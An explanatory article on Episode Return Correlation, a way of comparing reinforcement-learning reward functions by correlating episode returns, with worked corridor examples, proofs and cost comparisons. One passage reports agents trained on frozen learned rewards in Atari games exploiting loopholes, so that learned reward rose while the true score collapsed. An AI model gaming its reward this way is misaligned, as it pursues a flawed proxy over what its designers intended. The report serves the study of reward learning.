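# Comparing reward functions by the Pearson correlation of their episode returns

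## Reward functions, returns and the problem of comparing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Designers specify the agent's task with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each move the agent can make. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) measures how much two reward functions differ. To compute it, researchers score the same runs of the agent with both functions, total the rewards for each run, and take the Pearson correlation of the two lists of totals, which is the standard measure of how closely paired numbers follow a straight line. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues named the method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) and used it as a baseline for EPIC, their own more elaborate method.

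### A robot in a corridor

A robot moves along a corridor of four cells, each numbered by its distance from the goal, which is cell 0 at the right-hand end. The robot's state, s, is the cell it is in, and in every state it can take one of two actions, a: left or right. A transition is one step from state s by action a to a next state s′, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state. On a dry floor, "right" always moves the robot one cell to the right, but on a wet floor the wheels might spin and leave it where it was, say one time in ten. The start-state distribution gives the probability of each starting cell, which here is one half for cell 3 and one half for cell 2. Once the robot reaches the goal, it stays there.

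The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives 1 for the move into cell 0 and 0 for every other move. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes one step later is worth nine tenths as much. The states, actions, transition rule, start-state distribution, discount factor and reward function together form a Markov decision process.

An episode, or trajectory, is one sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). Its return g is the discounted sum of its rewards:

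g(τ; R) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

If the robot starts in cell 3 and goes straight to the goal, it collects 0, 0 and then 1, so the return is 0.9² = 0.81. If it takes a step back on the way (right, left, right, right, right), it collects the 1 two steps later and the return drops to 0.9⁴, about 0.66. If it starts in cell 2 and goes straight to the goal, the return is 0.9.

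A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The same policy can produce many different episodes, because the start is random and the floor may be too, so what one wants to maximise is the average, the expected return:

J(π) = E[g(τ; R)], where τ ranges over the episodes that π produces.

Gleave and colleagues write G(π) for this quantity. On the dry floor, the policy "always right" has J = (0.81 + 0.9)/2 = 0.855, and no policy has a higher J. A policy with the highest J is optimal. There can be several optimal policies because, for example, the robot's action in cell 0 makes no difference. Together they form the optimal-policy set. Ranking all policies by J gives the policy ordering, which determines the optimal-policy set and also ranks the remaining policies.

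### Learned rewards and the usual check on them

The robot's reward takes one line of code, but for most real tasks nobody can write R down. Gleave and colleagues point out that even for inserting a peg from camera images, engineers must usually learn the reward from data. The data might be demonstrations of the task, people's choices between pairs of clips, or both, and they tend to fit more than one reward function. As an extreme case, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) mention in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a reward function giving 0 for everything makes any demonstrations look optimal.

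People need to know how close a learned reward function, R̂, is to the true one. A benchmark provides a true reward for this comparison. For example, researchers can hide a video game's score during training and then use it to evaluate R̂. Where no such score exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute on a large body of human data and evaluating other learned rewards against that. Outside benchmarks, they suggest the more modest use of comparing the rewards that different methods learn and putting more trust in the larger clusters. That seems right only to the extent that the methods don't share a flaw, and methods that learn from the same people's judgements could easily share one.

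The usual way to check R̂ is indirect: one trains a policy on it and observes what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method (a rollout is an episode run under a given policy) and trace it back to the earliest work on inferring rewards from demonstrations. They find that a wrong reward can pass this check, and that a reward matching what the user wants can fail it because the training algorithm may not find a policy that does well on that reward.

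In their example of a wrong reward that passes, an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the model learns the order A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wants, so anyone watching would approve the reward. In a new environment where A is out of reach, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least, although B is available. Watching the agent longer in the first environment would not have helped, because the mistaken order of B and C did not affect its behaviour there.

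Failures are also hard to diagnose, because a poor final score can have several causes. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without access to the score and listed four possible causes of a bad result. The reward model may not fit its data, or the agent may not maximise the learned reward. When humans provide the labels, they may also make mistakes or have an idea of good play that differs from the game's score.

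The rollout check is also slower than EPIC. In the slides for their conference talk, Gleave and colleagues reported that it took a little over four hours for three training runs in a simple control task, while a rough comparison with EPIC took 17 seconds. A much more precise EPIC run took nearly two hours, so the size of the gap depends on how much precision one needs.

An alternative that takes less computation is to test R̂ on held-out data, as with any other trained model. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that this guarantees accuracy only on data like the test data, and that optimising a policy for R̂ moves the agent away from such data. The objection applies to every comparison based on sampled episodes, including ERC.

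### Why subtraction misleads

Both reward functions are tables of numbers, so an obvious way to compare them is to subtract one from the other at each transition. The L₂ distance is the square root of the sum (or, in some versions, the average) of the squared differences.

The robot example shows that the size of the gap between two reward functions doesn't tell us whether they rank policies alike. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for reaching the goal and another gives 100. The gap on that transition is 99, and it could be made arbitrarily large, yet every return is only multiplied by a constant and every policy keeps its rank. Now suppose one reward function gives 0.01 for reaching the goal and another gives −0.01. The gap is only 0.02, but the robot should head for the goal under the first and stay away forever under the second. Skalse and colleagues point out that, in general, R and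 c·R order all policies alike for any positive c, however far apart they are in L₂, while ε·R and −ε·R order them in reverse, however close they are (leaving aside constant rewards).

Differences in scale are easy to remove by dividing each reward function by its overall size before subtracting. But this division does not remove another kind of difference that also leaves behaviour unchanged.

### Potential shaping

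The robot's reward is sparse: it receives only zeros until it reaches the goal, which could take a very long time in a longer corridor. Designers therefore add hints, a practice known as reward shaping, but careless hints backfire. Suppose the designer adds 1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. Going straight from cell 3 now earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 in hints plus 0.81 for the goal, a total of 3.52. Shuttling between cells 3 and 2 forever earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

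Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of hint that is safe. Pick any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add to the reward of each transition

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. A step towards higher potential earns a bonus, and the step back costs something. Over an episode of n steps the additions nearly all cancel:

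[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

= γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same power of γ, so the two cancel. If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀).

In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. The step from 3 to 2 then earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 in shaping, the step from 2 to 1 earns 1.1, the step into the goal earns 1, and the retreat from 2 to 3 earns −0.7. Going straight from cell 3 adds 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3 to the return. The dithering episode from earlier adds 1.2 − 0.63 + 0.972 + 0.8019 + 0.6561 = 3. Whatever the robot does, it gets 3 extra if it starts in cell 3 and 2 extra if it starts in cell 2. The policy doesn't affect the starting cell, so shaping raises every policy's expected return by the same amount and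 doesn't change their ordering. However, the shaped and original rewards have very different tables, so subtracting one from the other would show a large difference.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of addition can lead to suboptimal policies, unless one assumes something more about the environment. That is why Gleave and colleagues count two bounded reward functions as equivalent exactly when

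R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some positive λ and some bounded Φ. Equivalent rewards in this sense have the same optimal policies for every start-state distribution and every transition rule, on wet floors and dry ones. The definition also takes in adding a constant c to every reward, which in a discounted task is the same as shaping with the constant potential Φ = c/(γ − 1).

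### Distances that may be zero

A useful distance between reward functions should therefore be able to give zero for two functions that differ as tables. An ordinary metric rules that out, since there a distance of zero means that the two things are identical. A pseudometric drops this one requirement and keeps the rest. It is a function d that is never negative and satisfies, for all x, y and z:

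- d(x, x) = 0
- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

The last condition, the triangle inequality, has a practical use that Gleave and colleagues describe for EPIC and that applies to any pseudometric. Suppose the true reward R is impractical to query often, perhaps because each query takes a person's time. One can build a proxy R_P within distance ε of R once, then compare each learned reward with the proxy instead. A learned reward's distance to R is at most ε greater than its distance to the proxy.

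Being a pseudometric is a weak requirement, since even a function that gives 0 for every pair of reward functions satisfies it. A useful distance also needs to give 0 to the pairs that lead to the same behaviour, and only to those.

### From scatter plots to a distance

Before anyone proposed a distance between reward functions, researchers compared them using plots. Ibarz and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences between clips of 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds of play. After training, they fixed the agent and the model, summed the true and learned rewards over stretches of 25 and 1000 steps, and plotted one total against the other. They used stretches rather than whole games because their set-up hid the ends of games from the agent and ran play together as one continuous episode. They wrote that alignment is perfect if the two rewards are equal up to an affine-linear transformation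 (multiply by a constant, add a constant), in which case all the points lie on a straight line. The line must also slope upward, because a downward slope would mean that the model had learned the opposite of the true reward.

In Enduro, a racing game, the learned reward aligned well with the game's score, especially over long stretches of play. In Q\*bert, the model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but this hardly mattered over 1000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model trained on human labels failed, partly because the labeller penalised deaths and the game's score does not.

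Ibarz and colleagues also ran a test that shows why such a plot shouldn't be trusted too far. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. They found loopholes, and the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to the looser fit over short stretches, because an agent can exploit learned reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment, an error that totals over long stretches can hide.

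Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX, takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and learns a reward function that gives higher totals to the higher-ranked ones. They plotted the predicted return of whole episodes, rescaled to the range of the true return, against the true return. They included episodes much better than any demonstration to see whether the learned reward extrapolated. Among three simulated walking robots, the correlation was weakest for Ant, where one of the trained policies did worse than its demonstrator. In five of eight Atari games, the predicted return correlated well with the score, and the trained policy clearly beat the demonstrations. The correlation was weaker in Pong, Hero and Q\*bert, and the policy trained on Hero scored zero.

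Q\*bert is an exception. The plot showed a poor correlation, but the policy scored about 32,300 points, compared with 800 for the best demonstration. The policy had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appears in none of the demonstrations. This is only one game, and the training algorithm may have succeeded by luck despite a mediocre reward, but it shows that a weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean the policy will fail.

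Both teams read their plots by eye. Gleave and colleagues cite both sets of plots as the inspiration for ERC, which instead computes the Pearson distance, a rescaled form of the correlation, between the returns on the two axes.

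## How the distance is computed from a set of episodes

Gleave and colleagues define the ERC distance in two steps. For two random quantities X and Y with Pearson correlation ρ(X, Y), the Pearson distance is

D_ρ(X, Y) = √((1 − ρ(X, Y)) / 2).

Now let 𝒟 be a probability distribution over trajectories, and let E be a random trajectory from 𝒟. The ERC distance between two reward functions R_A and R_B is the Pearson distance between the two returns of E:

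D_ERC(R_A, R_B) = D_ρ(g(E; R_A), g(E; R_B)).

The definition of the ERC distance includes the coverage distribution 𝒟. Two reward functions can be close on one set of episodes and far apart on another, so an ERC distance means little without a description of the episodes used to compute it.

### The procedure

The exact correlation over 𝒟 is rarely available, so one estimates it from a sample:

1. Choose a coverage distribution, usually by choosing a policy to run.
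2. Run the policy and store n complete episodes.
3. Score every episode with both reward functions, using the same discount factor γ. Episode i gets the return xᵢ under R_A and yᵢ under R_B.
4. Compute the correlation of the two lists, where x̄ and ȳ are their means: ρ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).
5. Convert ρ into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2).

Gleave and colleagues mostly ran a policy that picks actions at random. In PointMaze, where the agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal, they also used an expert policy and a mixture of the two that had a 5% chance of switching between them at each step.

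Computing the distance doesn't require training a policy or knowing the transition rule. The reward function can be a black box as long as one can query it on each transition. Without discounting, a source that gives only the total reward for each episode, such as a game's final score, is enough.

ERC needs whole episodes. Gleave and colleagues also tested EPIC on transitions in which each state was sampled independently of the one before, and they had to leave ERC out of those tests because there were no episodes to score.

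Episodes of endless tasks have to be cut off at some step, and the discount factor γ determines how much this affects the return. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps into the episode is multiplied by about 0.005, so stopping there loses very little. All these experiments use γ = 0.99, which multiplies the same reward by about 0.6, so the rewards after the cut-off can outweigh those before it.

### Five episodes by hand

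Suppose five episodes have returns of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 under R_A, and 1, 2, 6, 5 and 11 under R_B. The mean returns are 4 and 5.

| Episode | Return under R_A | Return under R_B | Deviation, R_A | Deviation, R_B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The products add up to 46. The squared deviations add up to 40 for R_A and 62 for R_B. So ρ = 46/√(40 × 62) ≈ 0.924, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2) ≈ 0.195.

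Doubling R_B's returns and adding 100 gives 102, 104, 112, 110 and 122. The added 100 also raises the mean by 100, so it doesn't affect the deviations. The doubling raises the sum of the products of the deviations from 46 to 92 and R_B's sum of squared deviations from 62 to 248, and 92/√(40 × 248) is again 0.924. Any positive multiplier and any added constant cancel in this way, which is desirable because such changes to the returns don't change the optimal policies. A negative multiplier reverses the sign of ρ, so flipping the sign of R_B's returns changes ρ to −0.924 and the distance to 0.981.

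### Half the length of a chord

The formula for the distance looks arbitrary until one draws it. Treat the five deviations under R_A as the coordinates of an arrow in five-dimensional space, with one dimension per episode, and do the same for R_B. The arrows have lengths √40 and √62. Dividing each by its length gives two arrows of length 1:

- R_A: (−0.632, −0.316, 0, 0.316, 0.632)
- R_B: (−0.508, −0.381, 0.127, 0, 0.762)

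Multiplying the two arrows coordinate by coordinate and adding the products gives 0.924 again. Because both arrows have length 1, this sum is the cosine of the angle θ between them, so θ is about 22.5 degrees. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) describes Pearson correlation as cosine similarity applied to centred data.

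Both arrows start at the centre of a sphere of radius 1 and end on its surface. By the law of cosines, the straight line between their tips, a chord of the sphere, has length

√(1 + 1 − 2cos θ) = √(2 − 2ρ),

which is exactly twice the Pearson distance. In the example the chord is 0.391 long, and half of it is 0.195. A little trigonometry gives the same quantity as sin(θ/2).

Skalse and colleagues write out this argument for EPIC, where each dimension is a transition instead of an episode. Gleave and colleagues had earlier stated the result without a proof. The result means that the Pearson distance is a form of subtraction. ERC subtracts returns after removing their mean and scale, whereas subtracting raw reward tables is misleading.

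### The triangle inequality

ERC is a pseudometric because it is half the straight-line distance between the points on the sphere that represent two reward functions. The straight line between two points is never longer than a path through a third, so the triangle inequality holds, and halving every length preserves it. ERC is also symmetric, and D(x, x) = 0. It isn't a full metric, because two different reward functions can correspond to the same point.

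Gleave and colleagues prove this with algebra, which also works when there are infinitely many possible episodes. For a random variable V that is not constant, let Z(V) be V minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation. Then Z(V) has mean 0 and mean square 1, and ρ(A, B) = E[Z(A)Z(B)]. Expanding a square gives

E[(Z(A) − Z(B))²] = 1 + 1 − 2ρ(A, B) = 4D_ρ(A, B)².

Take three variables W, X and Y, and write P = Z(W) − Z(X) and Q = Z(X) − Z(Y), so that P + Q = Z(W) − Z(Y). Then

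4D_ρ(W, Y)² = E[(P + Q)²] = E[P²] + E[Q²] + 2E[PQ].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the last expectation: E[PQ] ≤ √(E[P²]E[Q²]) = 4D_ρ(W, X)D_ρ(X, Y). Substituting gives

4D_ρ(W, Y)² ≤ 4(D_ρ(W, X) + D_ρ(X, Y))²,

and dividing by 4 and taking square roots gives the triangle inequality.

The proof also holds for a finite sample, with averages over the stored episodes in place of expectations, but only if all three comparisons use the same episodes rather than fresh ones for each pair.

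The square root in the definition is essential. In gene expression analysis, brain imaging and cyber security, "Pearson distance" usually means plain 1 − ρ, and Solo (2019), in *Pearson Distance is not a Distance*, shows that this quantity breaks the triangle inequality. A small example with three episodes is enough to see it:

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
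| R_B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R_C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.5 between R_A and R_B, 0.5 between R_B and R_C, and −0.5 between R_A and R_C. With 1 − ρ as the distance, R_A to R_B and R_B to R_C are 0.5 each, but R_A to R_C is 1.5, which violates the triangle inequality because it is more than their sum of 1. With the Pearson distance, the first two are still 0.5 each, but R_A to R_C is 0.866, so the inequality holds.

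Solo is worried about clustering, where one wants to conclude that X is close to Z if X is close to Y and Y is close to Z. The same reasoning applies when a proxy stands in for a true reward that is hard to evaluate. If a learned reward and the true reward each correlate at 0.98 with the proxy, each is at distance 0.1 from it. They are then at most 0.2 apart, so their correlation with each other is at least 0.92.

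### Reading the number

| Correlation ρ | Angle between the arrows | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.5 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.707 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 0.866 |
| −1 | 180° | 1 |

To go back from a distance D to the correlation, use ρ = 1 − 2D².

On this scale, uncorrelated returns have a distance of 0.707, and only exactly opposed returns reach 1. For example, Gleave and colleagues report EPIC distances of around 0.71 between rewards for running and rewards for backflips in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. These distances correspond to a correlation of about zero, not to rewards that are 71% of the way to opposite.

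When the distance is near zero, it is also very sensitive to small changes in the correlation. A correlation of 0.98, which would count as excellent in most fields, gives a distance of 0.1, and a distance of 0.05 requires a correlation of 0.995.

The choice of scale doesn't affect which of several learned rewards comes out closest to the true one. Van Dongen and Enright point out that the angle θ and sin(θ/2) always put pairs in the same order, and ranking by ρ, highest first, gives that order too. The scale does matter when adding distances or setting a threshold.

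### Constant returns and extreme returns

If a reward function gives every sampled episode the same return, its deviations from the mean are all zero, so the formula for ρ becomes 0/0 and the distance is undefined. The proof by Gleave and colleagues leaves this case out. A reward function that is zero everywhere always has this problem, but a good one can have it too. For example, in a long corridor with a reward only at the goal, a random policy might not reach the goal in any sampled episode, so every return would be 0.

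Later distances fill this gap by convention. STARC, which Skalse and colleagues built from standardised reward functions, leaves a reward function at zero when the norm it would be divided by is zero. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version with the same half-chord formula. In that version, every reward function that gives all policies the same expected return is at the centre of the sphere, so its distance from any reward function that distinguishes between policies is 0.5.

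ERC could use the same convention, and the triangle inequality would still hold because the centre is just another point in the space. But a constant return would then be closer to the true reward (0.5) than an unrelated one (0.707), which is hard to defend. With a sparse reward, the convention would also make a bad sample look like a valid result. Reporting the distance as undefined and collecting more varied episodes seems safer.

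Samples with very little variety also make the distance uninformative. On the dry floor of the four-cell corridor, the policy "always right" produces only two different episodes, with returns 0.81 and 0.9. Two points always lie on a straight line, so any other reward function that gives these two episodes different returns is at a distance of exactly 0 or 1, however many times one runs the policy.

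The opposite problem occurs when a few extreme returns dominate the correlation. Suppose R_A gives five episodes the returns 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, while R_B gives them 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. The two rank the episodes in reverse order, and the distance is 1. Adding a sixth episode with a return of 100 under both raises the correlation to 0.99 and lowers the distance to 0.07. Both means are now 20, so the sixth episode contributes 80 × 80 = 6,400 of the 7,640 in the sum of the products of deviations, and the disagreement about the other five has little effect on the distance.

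This can easily happen in tasks where a rare crash or jackpot has a far larger effect on the return than anything else, so the scatter plot is worth checking as well as the number. Correlating ranks instead of returns (the Spearman correlation) weakens the effect, and van Dongen and Enright show that the same conversion also turns this correlation into a proper distance. In the example, the rank version is 0.76. But ranks discard the sizes of the returns, which matter when comparing policies by average return.

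### Running time and sampling error

Gleave and colleagues timed the methods on PointMass, a task in which the agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the middle. They compared five hand-written reward functions in all 25 pairings. Their tests included a second baseline, NPEC, which searches for the version of one reward function, among all those equivalent to it, that lies nearest to the other. Gleave and colleagues report these costs:

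| Method | Time (seconds) | Environment steps | Reward queries | Mean width of 95% interval | Greatest width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, quick version | 17 | 8,192 | 16.7 million | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full version | 6,738 | 65,536 | 1.07 billion | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| ERC | 1,376 | 6.55 million | 6.55 million | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 29,769 | 75 million | 75 million | 0.066 | 0.316 |
| Training policies | 14,745 | 75 million | 75 million | – | – |

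The time for training policies is an estimate, based on how long it took to train one.

ERC took about 23 minutes, some 80 times as long as the quick version of EPIC, and its intervals were somewhat narrower on average. It used 131,072 episodes of 50 steps each, and each episode supplies one point for the correlation. The quick version of EPIC correlates rewards on single transitions, so it gets 4,096 points from 8,192 steps. ERC is therefore at a large disadvantage where environment steps are hard to collect, as on a physical robot.

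But ERC used fewer than half as many reward queries as even the quick version of EPIC, because EPIC has to evaluate each reward function on many extra transitions to remove the shaping. If the reward function is a large neural network and the episodes already exist, ERC could well need less computation than EPIC.

Correlating two lists takes almost no time, so Gleave and colleagues could estimate the sampling error with 10,000 bootstrap samples. For each one, they drew a new set of the same size at random from the stored episodes, allowing repeats, and recomputed the distance. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For EPIC and NPEC, they repeated the whole computation with different random seeds and applied the bootstrap to those results.

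Such intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the width takes four times as many. One ERC distance of 0.56 in PointMass had an interval about 0.004 wide. With 1,000 episodes, the width would probably be closer to 0.05, which is narrow enough to tell a good reward from a poor one but not to separate two good ones. In their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues recommend adding samples for EPIC until the interval is small enough, a rule of thumb that also suits ERC.

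The precision of the estimate depends on where the episodes go as well as how many there are. In PointMaze, with random actions, the ERC distances from the true reward to four learned rewards all had bootstrap intervals within 1% of the estimate. For a reward function called Mirage, the margin was 28.5%, with an estimate of 0.035 and an interval from 0.026 to 0.045. Gleave and colleagues had designed Mirage to match the true reward everywhere except near one spot that the agent rarely visits. The distance therefore comes entirely from the few episodes that pass near that spot, and the number of these varies between bootstrap samples. If no episode had gone there, every bootstrap sample would have given a distance of zero, and the interval would have had zero width.

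A narrow interval also does not mean that the distance predicts behaviour well. The PointMass distance was 0.56, with an interval of 0.004, even though the two reward functions differ only by potential shaping and so have the same optimal policies.

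## Why positive affine changes of return leave optimal policies alone

Suppose the designer of the corridor task charges the robot for time instead of paying it for arriving. The original reward function, R_A, gives 1 for the move into the goal and 0 for every other move. The new one, R_B, gives −1 for every move up to and including the one into the goal, and 0 after that. As tables they look quite different, but with γ = 0.9 their returns are closely linked:

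| Episode | Return under R_A | Return under R_B |
|---|---|---|
| From cell 2 straight to the goal | 0.9 | −1.9 |
| From cell 3 straight to the goal | 0.81 | −2.71 |
| From cell 3 with one step back | 0.656 | −4.095 |
| Never reaches the goal | 0 | −10 |

In each row, the return under R_B is 9 times the return under R_A, minus 10. All other episodes fit the same rule. An episode that reaches the goal in n moves has return 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ under R_A and −(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = −10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) under R_B, which equals 9 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 10. The ERC distance is therefore 0 on any sample with at least two different returns. The two reward functions also have the same optimal policies, and the proof is short.

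### From episodes to policies

Call an episode possible if it begins in a state where the agent can start and every transition in it has a probability above zero. Suppose there are two numbers, λ > 0 and c, such that

g(τ; R_B) = λg(τ; R_A) + c

for every possible episode τ. A policy π produces only possible episodes, and averaging both sides over them gives

J_B(π) = E[λg(τ; R_A) + c] = λJ_A(π) + c.

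Because λ is positive and both λ and c are the same for every policy, a policy with a higher J_A than another also has a higher J_B, and policies that tie under R_A tie under R_B. The two rewards therefore give the same policy ordering and the same set of optimal policies. In the corridor, "always right" has J_A = 0.855 and J_B = 9 × 0.855 − 10 = −2.305, and it is optimal under both.

The proof does not depend on how the policy picks its actions, so it also covers policies that remember earlier parts of the episode. It also does not depend on how likely each episode is. A wet floor makes the straight run to the goal less likely, but each episode's return under R_B is still 9 times its return under R_A, minus 10, even if the wheels spin. R_A and R_B therefore still agree on which policies are better. Regret scales with λ, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best under R_A falls 0.9 short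 under R_B.

A negative λ reverses the policy ordering. If the designer gives the robot a reward of +1 per move instead of −1, the return becomes 10 − 9g(τ; R_A). Its correlation with the return under R_A is then −1, and the best policy never reaches the goal.

The result also applies only to policies that maximise expected return and nothing else. Some training methods encourage random behaviour by giving the agent a bonus at each step, equal to α times the entropy of its action probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Multiplying all rewards by 10 then has the same effect as dividing α by 10, so the agent acts less randomly. For a single choice between three actions with returns 1, 0 and 0, and with α = 1, the best policy for the combined objective picks the first action with probability 0.58. After multiplying the rewards by 10, it picks that action with probability 0.9999,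 although the ERC distance between the two reward functions is 0. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that potential shaping does not change such a policy but that a change of scale generally does.

### A correlation of exactly 1

The proof needs an affine relation between returns, whereas ERC measures a correlation. The two requirements coincide when ρ = 1.

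Multiplying returns by a positive constant or adding a constant to them does not change their correlation, so the distance is 0 whenever R_B's returns are a positive affine function of R_A's.

For the other direction, let Z_A and Z_B be the standardised returns from the proof of the triangle inequality, which satisfy E[(Z_A − Z_B)²] = 2 − 2ρ. If ρ = 1, the average of the squares is 0. Squares are never negative, so Z_A = Z_B in every sampled episode (or, for an infinite set of episodes, with probability 1). Writing m for the mean return and σ for the standard deviation, this means

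(g_B − m_B)/σ_B = (g_A − m_A)/σ_A,

and solving for g_B gives

g_B = (σ_B/σ_A)g_A + m_B − (σ_B/σ_A)m_A.

This is an affine relation with positive slope λ = σ_B/σ_A. An easy way to test it is to estimate λ and c from one set of episodes, then check whether they predict the returns of episodes from a different policy.

Such a test is worthwhile because ρ = 1 in a finite sample establishes the relation only for the sampled episodes, while the conclusion about policies needs it for all possible ones. In a discounted task with finitely many states and actions, calculating ρ exactly could establish the relation for every possible episode. If the sampling policy gives every action a positive probability in every state, every possible opening of an episode occurs with positive probability. Two episodes that share a long enough opening have almost the same return, so a relation that holds with probability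 1 must hold for every possible episode.

### Why a straight line and not any rising curve

A strictly increasing function that isn't affine, such as squaring positive returns or taking their logarithms, keeps the episodes in the same order but can still change which policy is optimal. This is because the agent chooses between policies, and when chance plays a part, a policy gives a probability distribution over episodes instead of a single episode.

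Suppose the agent makes a single decision. A safe action returns 1, and a gamble returns either 0 or 1.9 with equal probability. The gamble returns 0.95 on average, so the safe action is optimal. A second reward function raises the 1.9 to 3 and changes nothing else. Both reward functions rank the three possible episodes in the same order, so the rank correlation between their returns is 1, but the gamble now returns 1.5 on average and is optimal.

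The Pearson correlation does register the change. If half the sampled episodes are safe ones and the rest split evenly between the gamble's two outcomes, ρ falls to about 0.96. The size of the fall isn't a reliable guide to behaviour, though, as other values of the jackpot show:

| Jackpot under R_B | Average return of the gamble | Optimal action | Pearson ρ with R_A | ERC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
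| 1.9 (same as R_A) | 0.95 | Safe | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | Safe | 0.920 | 0.20 |
| 2.1 | 1.05 | Gamble | 0.997 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.50 | Gamble | 0.964 | 0.13 |

Only a correlation of ρ = 1 guarantees that the optimal action stays the same. A jackpot of 2.1 changes the optimal action even though the correlation is 0.997. A jackpot of 1.2 does not change it, although it gives the greatest distance in the table.

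Economists study this problem in the theory of choice under risk, where a lottery gives various prizes with certain probabilities. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, one can assign each prize a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding any constant leaves every preference unchanged, and no other change to the utilities does. Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to reinforcement learning by treating episodes as the prizes and their returns as the utilities.

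It is fairly easy to see why only affine changes survive. Let b be an episode with the highest return, w one with the lowest, and e any other episode. Some lottery that gives b with probability p and w otherwise is worth exactly as much as e, and its p is

p = (g(e) − g(w)) / (g(b) − g(w)).

Two return functions that rank all lotteries the same way must give the same p, so they must place e the same fraction of the way from the worst episode to the best. Once these fractions are fixed for all episodes, only g(w) and g(b) remain to be chosen, which amounts to choosing a constant and a positive scale.

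In the example, e is the safe episode. With a jackpot of 1.9, p is 1/1.9, or about 0.53, so a gamble has to win at least 53% of the time to be worth taking. With a jackpot of 3, it has to win only a third of the time. The gamble on offer wins half the time, so it is worth taking with a jackpot of 3 but not with 1.9. The order of the three episodes implies only that p is between 0 and 1.

If nothing in the task is random after the start, the agent can choose the best episode from each starting state, and any increasing function of return leaves that episode the best. A rank correlation of 1 over all possible episodes then guarantees the same optimal policies, so a Pearson correlation of 1 isn't necessary. But ranks still don't determine the order of the other policies, since a policy may itself act at random. Suppose three actions return 0, 1 and 1.9 for certain. Always taking the middle action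 returns 1, which is better than the expected return of 0.95 from tossing a coin between the other two. If 1.9 becomes 3, the coin toss is better, with an expected return of 1.5, although the best action hasn't changed.

The difference between order and size also matters when people supply the data. Shown the safe episode and the jackpot episode, a labeller who never makes mistakes prefers the jackpot every time, whether it is worth 1.9 or 3. A common model of human error instead gives the probability of preferring episode τ₂ to τ₁ as

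exp(βg(τ₂)) / (exp(βg(τ₁)) + exp(βg(τ₂))),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the labeller picks the jackpot 71% of the time if it is worth 1.9 and 88% of the time if it is worth 3. Mistakes therefore reveal something about the size of the returns that perfect answers leave out. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a known β, comparisons of this kind determine the return of every possible episode up to one shared constant. They add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors, and real labellers are unlikely to follow the formula exactly.

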